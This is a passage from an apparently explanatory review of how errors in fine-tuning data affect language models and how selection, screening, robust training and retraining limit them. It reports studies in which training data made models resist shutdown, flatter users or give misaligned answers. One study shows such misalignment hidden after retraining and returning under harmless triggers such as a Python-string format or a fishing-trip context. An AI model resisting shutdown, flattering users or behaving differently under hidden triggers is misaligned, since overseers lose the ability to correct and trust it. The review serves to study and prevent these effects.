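Each method chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has more than a million, or from about 440,000 real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection and on five random draws of the same size.

None of the six methods was significantly better than random choice for either model or dataset. With Qwen2 and OpenHermes, for example, the five random draws averaged between 57.0 and 59.3 over several benchmarks, and the methods between 54.0 and 59.6. ZIP, which favours text with little repetition, slightly beat all five draws on WildChat but not on OpenHermes.

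Each of the study's significance tests relied on a handful of benchmark scores and could have missed a small benefit, so the study doesn't prove that the methods are useless. It also left out methods like the one in *AlpaGasus*, because using an outside model to score millions of examples would be too expensive.

Random choice does well partly because it preserves the mix of subjects in the data. Selecting examples by a score that favours one kind of text can produce a lopsided dataset. One of the six methods picked the examples with the highest loss, which tend to have long answers. When Xia and colleagues changed it to choose from every cluster of similar examples, its average result rose by 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama 3.

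Ivison and colleagues found a method that beat random selection from much larger pools of data. They selected 326,000 examples from 5.8 million, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them and averaged its scores on seven tests.

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 41.3 |
| IFD | 35.7 |
| Tülu 2, a mixture chosen by people | 49.5 |
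| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ compares the base model's internal representation of each candidate with its representations of a few sample questions and answers, then picks the most similar candidates. In the table, the samples came from the same kinds of task as the tests. Producing all the representations takes a lot of computation, so for the same total computing power, RDS+ beat random choice only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

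Newer studies disagree about how much selection helps. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for selecting 500 to 10,000 examples for a particular task under the same conditions. A gradient-based method, related to those for tracing a model's faults, often did best with small selections, but its advantage shrank as the selections grew. Random choice often matched or beat popular methods. The best method also changed with the pool of data, and in some cases fine-tuning did not improve the model, whichever selection was used.

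Two studies that introduce new methods report more favourable results. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and kept the training identical across methods. Its average scores were about 1–3% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best competing method. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset. Models of three sizes did better when trained on this selection than when trained on 50,000 random examples or the full dataset.

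It therefore seems possible to beat random choice, but these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of errors. Most of the methods select for relevance, variety or difficulty, and examples with wrong answers can have all three. A method could beat random choice without removing any errors, or remove many and still lose because it also discarded examples on useful subjects. To measure the effect of errors alone, researchers would have to correct the wrong answers and leave everything else unchanged.

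### Gains in accuracy and gains in style

Many selection studies use a language model to judge the results, and its scores can depend on an answer's length or manner as well as its accuracy. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, IFD had the lowest average score of all the methods but did very well on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges chat answers.

| Selection | AlpacaEval | MMLU | SQuAD, questions about a passage |
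|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 51.5 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 2 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 86.9 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 45.7 | 17.0 |

A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen IFD. Ivison and colleagues attribute its high score there to its tendency to select examples written by GPT models, whose style tends to score well on that benchmark. Style may also partly explain the collapse on SQuAD, where the expected answer is a short phrase from the passage and a correct but chatty answer can score badly.

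They saw a similar trade-off with Llama 3.1 8B when they gave RDS+ different sample questions. Questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, raised the AlpacaEval score from 80.2 to 84.5 but lowered the average over all seven tests from 76.1 to 67.3, below the 74.7 for random choice. *H-MSAE* also gained more on subjective tests than on objective ones, so part of its advantage may be in style.

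Selecting long examples can also improve scores on objective tests. Xia and colleagues selected examples by token length within each cluster of OpenHermes, then tested the fine-tuned models on mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions. Llama 3 averaged 56.2, above all five random draws (51.6 to 54.0), while Qwen2 averaged 58.2, within the random range. Long examples may show a weaker model more of the steps in a solution, but they can still contain errors.

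The results of *AlpaGasus* fit this pattern, since filtering improved the models' ratings from GPT-4 much more clearly than their benchmark scores. A direct test of truthfulness would count the false claims in each model's answers, as researchers did with biographies when they fitted demonstrations to a model's knowledge. It would also compare answers of similar length, because a model can make fewer false claims by writing less.

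### Screening data for side effects

Filters that check one answer at a time can miss a dataset whose examples look harmless but change a model's behaviour in other contexts. *Persona Vectors*, the 2025 study whose flawed datasets later researchers reused, proposed examining the model's internal activity instead. Lambert explains that a persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a character trait, and that software can find it automatically from a description of the trait. He says it can be used to screen data before training by flagging examples that would push the model in that direction.

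*DataShield* (2026) describes a similar screen in more detail. It uses a direction for compliance, the tendency to go along with requests, including harmful ones. The score for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ is

$$s(x,y) = (\bar{h}_y - h_x)\cdot v$$

where $\bar{h}_y$ is the model's average activity over the answer's tokens, $h_x$ is its activity at the last token of the prompt and $v$ is the direction. Subtracting $h_x$ gives a cheap estimate of how far the demonstrated answer departs from what the model would have written.

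Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much more likely to give harmful answers when someone tried to extract them. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left them about as safe as before. The trial compared the two ends of the ranking, so deleting the worst few per cent of an ordinary dataset would probably make less difference. The developer also has to decide in advance which trait to look for.

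In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples, then added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. Each dataset made models favour a particular animal, place or politician that it never mentioned, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

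| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of three changes, though it greatly underestimated the size of the one for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the true rate collapsed. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so a forecast made without knowing the outcome would probably be less accurate.

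People or language models can also read the data. In the test from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 21 machine-learning researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose a dataset's side effect from eight possibilities, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Guessing would have been right up to 50% of the time, because most of the datasets had several of these effects and any of them counted as correct.

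These scores partly depend on one common effect, "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed a dataset's main effect. Someone who gave it every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. When only the main effect counts, the model still did much better than the researchers. It was right 57% of the time and they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

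Developers usually have to judge whether a dataset has a side effect at all, which is harder than picking a known side effect from a list of eight. *Alignment Forecasting* tested whether forecasters could predict if a given dataset would make a given model worse in a particular way, such as by making it flatter users. The test included harmless datasets, and only about 22% of the cases showed a clear increase in bad behaviour. Although GPT-5.6 Sol was good at guessing which effect a dataset has, it was right only 48.8% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of cases with and without a clear increase, no better than chance.

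A more elaborate forecaster did better. It combined a language model's report on the data with how often each kind of failure generally occurs and how the target model behaved before training. Given one case where the behaviour got worse and one where it did not, it would rank the first as more likely to get worse about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best directly prompted model.

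The researchers then used these forecasts to delete examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations. On multiple-choice tests, this filtering led to the least added misalignment in all four fine-tuned models, although a filter that didn't use the forecasts tied with it in one. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose by 0.21 after training on a random half of the data, so using less data did not in itself make the model safer.

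## Trials of robust training and of retraining after the damage

Even a good filter leaves some errors in a dataset. Robust training methods limit how much a model learns from these errors, usually by giving suspicious examples less weight or by replacing their answers. If a model has already learned the errors, a developer can train it further on good examples. Both approaches have worked in trials, but researchers have tested most robust methods only on labels and other short answers, and further training can hide a fault without removing it.

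### Ignoring the examples with the highest loss

The ordinary loss has no upper limit. An answer that the model gives a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, compared with 0.7 for an answer with a probability of one half, so a few strange answers can have a large influence. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed ignoring such answers during training:

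1. Train on all the data in the ordinary way at first, because losses mean little until the model has learned something.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold $q$ that a chosen share $c$ of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above $q$ to zero, and update $q$ regularly.

They tested this on Gigaword, a collection of news texts with headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the supplied text, such as the day Microsoft released some software. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so loss helped identify the unsupported ones.

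Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article.

| Source of headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, random sampling | 2.96 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, choosing among likely headlines | 3.79 |

The last model generated several headlines for each article and chose one from the most likely 10%. The gain over beam search was 0.28, and this is the fairest comparison because beam search also looks for likely text. Choosing headlines this way made them much less varied.

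Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6, which removes 60 of every 100 examples. Only about 35 in 100 were unsupported, so the method must have dropped at least 25 good headlines. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that the method favours headlines that are easy to predict. This may be why the model got a higher rating than the journalists, who often added facts from elsewhere.

### Replacing suspicious answers

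Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, try to correct suspicious answers so that their prompts remain useful. The model being trained does most of the work:

1. It answers every training question twice, once directly and once after repeated reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker compares both answers with the recorded one. If they are consistent, the example counts as clean.
3. For each remaining question, the model sees the three most similar clean examples and answers again. A reviewer combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a new label.
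4. The method keeps the half of the relabelled examples in which the model was most confident, and trains on these and the clean ones.

The confidence score in the last step is the average loss per token on the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ to question $x$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

A low score means high confidence. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two of the five tests after fine-tuning on data with different shares of wrong answers.

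| Test and method | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no fine-tuning | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU, ordinary SFT | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| MMLU, RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| PubMedQA, no fine-tuning | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| PubMedQA, ordinary SFT | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| PubMedQA, RobustFT | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

At a 30% error rate, RobustFT scored 8.7 points higher on MMLU than ordinary SFT, but only 2.9 points higher than the original model. Most of its advantage over SFT therefore came from avoiding damage, which a developer could also have done by not fine-tuning. RobustFT's scores barely changed as the error rate rose to 70%, which suggests that it relied mainly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning and took little from the recorded answers. Luo and colleagues report no result for training on correct answers only, so the trial does not show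 how much the errors still lowered RobustFT's scores.

Without the checker, the MMLU score at a 30% error rate fell to 65.3, the same as with no fine-tuning. When the model itself picked out the bad examples, it scored 59.1, slightly worse than with ordinary SFT.

### Learning which annotators to trust

A developer who knows who wrote each answer has evidence about its accuracy that does not come from the model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use this to estimate how reliable each annotator is while the model is training. They assume that annotator $i$ either gives the answer the model would give or guesses at random among $K$ options:

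$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training estimates the reliability $\beta_i$ together with the model's weights by making the recorded labels as probable as possible. An annotator whose labels often fit the pattern in the rest of the data gets a high $\beta_i$.

Differentiating the loss shows what this does to each example. The update is the ordinary one multiplied by

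$$r = \frac{\beta_i\, p_\theta}{\beta_i\, p_\theta + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, $r$ is 0.64, so the example keeps most of its influence. If the reliability is 0.1, $r$ is only 0.02.

The team tested REALM on Flan-T5, a family of small Google models, using real labels from crowd workers. On three datasets where the workers varied widely in quality, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The largest gain was in detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. However, the team had built these training sets from the most and least accurate workers, which exaggerated the differences in quality that REALM exploits. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

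In simulations, three annotators each labelled different questions from five multiple-choice datasets. The table shows the largest model's average accuracy, which was 70.7% when every label was correct.

| Accuracy of the three annotators | Approximate error rate | Ordinary SFT | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 37% | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 55.8% | 64.4% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 63% | 47.1% | 64.4% |

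The last row makes REALM look better than it should, because an annotator who is right only 10% of the time does worse than guessing, especially when there are two options. On the two-option dataset, ordinary SFT scored 26% and REALM 76%, and that gap accounts for much of the average gain.

The simulations also included annotators whose errors followed a fixed rule, but each annotator had a different rule. None of the simulations included a misconception shared by most annotators, which would make the few who know better look unreliable. REALM needs a fixed list of possible labels, so it cannot yet handle the free-form answers in most demonstrations.

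### Separate rules for separate kinds of error

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied models that mark the names of people, places and other entities in a text. Large language models had labelled the training data, and their mistakes included missing names and marking ordinary words as names.

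The method compares the label $\tilde{y}$ recorded for each word with the model's current prediction $\hat{y}$, and gives the word a weight of

$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{y} \ne \tilde{y} \text{ and } \max_k p_\theta(k \mid x) \le \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training, the method ignores a word if the model disagrees with its label but is not confident in its own alternative. To set the threshold $\tau$, the method divides the disagreements into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group, using a statistical model of their scores. It can set a separate threshold for each kind of suspected error, or apply the rule to only one kind.

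The researchers tested 12 sets of labels with error rates of about 15% to 40%. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names found. The best version of the rule for each dataset improved F1 by an average of 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary training. The largest gain was 4.6 points, from 60.2 to 64.8, on labels with an error rate of 24.1%. Most of the mistakes in those labels were words wrongly marked as names, which the best version of the rule targeted.

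Using one threshold for all disagreements often made results worse. On a set of medical texts, it lowered the average F1 from 69.6 to 64.4, while a rule for overlooked names raised it to 70.7. A developer would therefore need to check some of the labels to learn which mistakes are common before choosing a rule. The gains are also small compared with the drop in scores that the errors cause. In a separate comparison, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that training on correct labels gave scores 9 to 17 points higher than training on the language models' labels.

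### Rare truths and plausible errors

Like filters based on the model's own probabilities, these methods can discard a true answer because it is surprising. If the model has never seen the opening date of a village library, loss truncation would probably drop the date and RobustFT might replace it with a wrong one. Dropping the date may reduce guessing, but it also keeps the model from learning when the library opened.

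Dropping the examples with the highest loss can make the data worse when most demonstrations share the same error. Suppose 75% of the demonstrations on successive percentage changes use the same wrong method, and by the time truncation begins the model has learned to give the wrong answer with 75% probability and the correct one with 25%. A wrong answer then has a loss of $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$ and a correct one has a loss of $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. If truncation drops a quarter of these examples, it drops all the correct ones, and the error rate rises from 75% to 100%.

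REALM can give surprising answers some protection, because they keep more of their weight when they come from a reliable annotator. The rule for names instead keeps labels to which the model assigns a very low probability. This can preserve a rare correct label, but it also preserves wrong labels that the model was right to score low. As noise-tolerance theory predicts, when most examples of some kind are wrong, the correction has to come from outside the data.

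### Low-rank adapters and early stopping

Two other defences take less compute and limit how much a model can memorise. LoRA, the best-known low-rank adapter, trains so few weights that it may have less room to store individual wrong answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found LoRA and similar methods generally more robust than full fine-tuning at error rates of 20–60%. LoRA showed no such benefit in the paper's own test, where GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning when 40% of the labels were flipped.

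LoRA also failed to protect the models in the RobustFT trial. Luo and colleagues used it for ordinary SFT too, and MMLU accuracy still fell from 65.3% to 47.5% when half the training answers were wrong. A small adapter may be unable to store thousands of unrelated mistakes but still able to learn one wrong method. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe work by Turner and colleagues in which even the smallest possible LoRA adapter, applied to a single weight matrix, was enough to produce emergent misalignment, a broad change in behaviour.

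Early stopping, the other defence, would have helped only slightly in the REALM trial. The model trained with ordinary SFT answered 42.3% of school science questions correctly after 200 updates and 40.1% after 1,000. In Cho's experiment, longer training made the model steadily worse only when every training answer was false.

If a developer chooses the stopping point using held-out examples that contain the same systematic errors as the training data, a model that has learned those errors will score higher. The defence therefore works best with a small set of carefully checked examples that the developer uses only for testing.

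### Retraining on correct examples

When prevention fails, the simplest repair is more SFT on better data. Cho took the LLaMA 2 model trained only on false answers and retrained it on correct ones. Performance recovered substantially on most benchmarks but did not reach the level of a model trained on correct answers from the start. He shows the result only in a chart, and it appears to come from a single run, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

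The model's below-chance scores suggested that it had mostly learned to avoid right answers. If so, a large recovery makes sense, because correct examples would only have to reverse that tendency. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining loss was permanent or would have disappeared with more training.

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment can disappear much faster. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which misaligned it, and then trained it on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, though 35 updates of four would be 140. The same amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

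The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The copy retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject may reverse the faulty training, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its wider effects.

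Fast recovery can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. This does not prove that length explains the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason to match the repair data to the faulty data in length and style.

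### Faults that return in the right context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of repair removes the fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired models could pass the standard tests. But when the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, misaligned answers returned, even after 10,000 good examples. The instruction was harmless but resembled the coding tasks in the faulty data.

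Mixing good and bad examples in a single dataset had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared with this instruction even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

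The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These results also qualify the original finding that training on insecure code causes no misalignment if the training prompts give an educational purpose for it. GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on that data, but the misalignment appeared only when the test prompts also included an educational purpose.

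Further training is still worthwhile, because it removes the bad behaviour from most conversations and makes it less frequent even when a trigger is present. But a developer who knows which examples were faulty should test the retrained model on prompts that resemble them. The chat examples used for retraining in this trial covered a different subject from the faulty code. Repeating the trial with secure code in their place would show whether retraining on the same subject removes the behaviour more thoroughly.

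Developers can also try to block the change during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that penalising internal features linked to misalignment failed in earlier work because the model learned to represent the same behaviour differently. The paper's own method completely removes the relevant direction from the model's activity, and the misalignment did not return in a second epoch. To use this method, a developer must first identify that direction.

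### What reinforcement learning can correct

Reinforcement learning after SFT can train some mistakes away when a program can check the answers. In a common version, each of several attempts at a problem earns a reward $R$ of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and its influence on training is

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has a value of 1.73 and each wrong one a value of −0.58, so the right method becomes more likely.

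This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that uses a wrong percentage method 75% of the time has a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. If it uses that method 99% of the time, the chance is about 8%. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Scattered mistakes should therefore be easier to correct than a systematic error that SFT has made nearly certain.

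The answer key used in reinforcement learning may also contain errors. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* distinguishes wrong answers in the key that the model never gives, which only waste its attempts, from those it sometimes gives, which lead training to reward the mistake. If a developer takes the key from the same faulty dataset as the demonstrations, reinforcement learning could strengthen the errors that SFT introduced.

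The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, some with wrong answer keys. When half the keys were wrong answers that the model would never give, its average score on six maths tests still rose from 24.8 to 36.1. With 10% wrong keys, it reached 44.5. The researchers then replaced a key with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. With half the keys wrong, this raised the score to 44.9. Across all error rates, the average gain was 3.6 points for wrong keys the model never matched and 3.9 for those it sometimes matched. Like other methods that rely on a model's own answers, this one could adopt a wrong answer as the key if most of the model's attempts share the same mistake.

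This kind of reinforcement learning also leaves errors that the program does not check for. It can reward a correct answer reached by false reasoning, and it has no direct way to correct invented details in a biography or bad advice about health insurance. Training on human preferences covers more of these cases but does not guarantee a full repair. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model was still misaligned in some contexts after such training.
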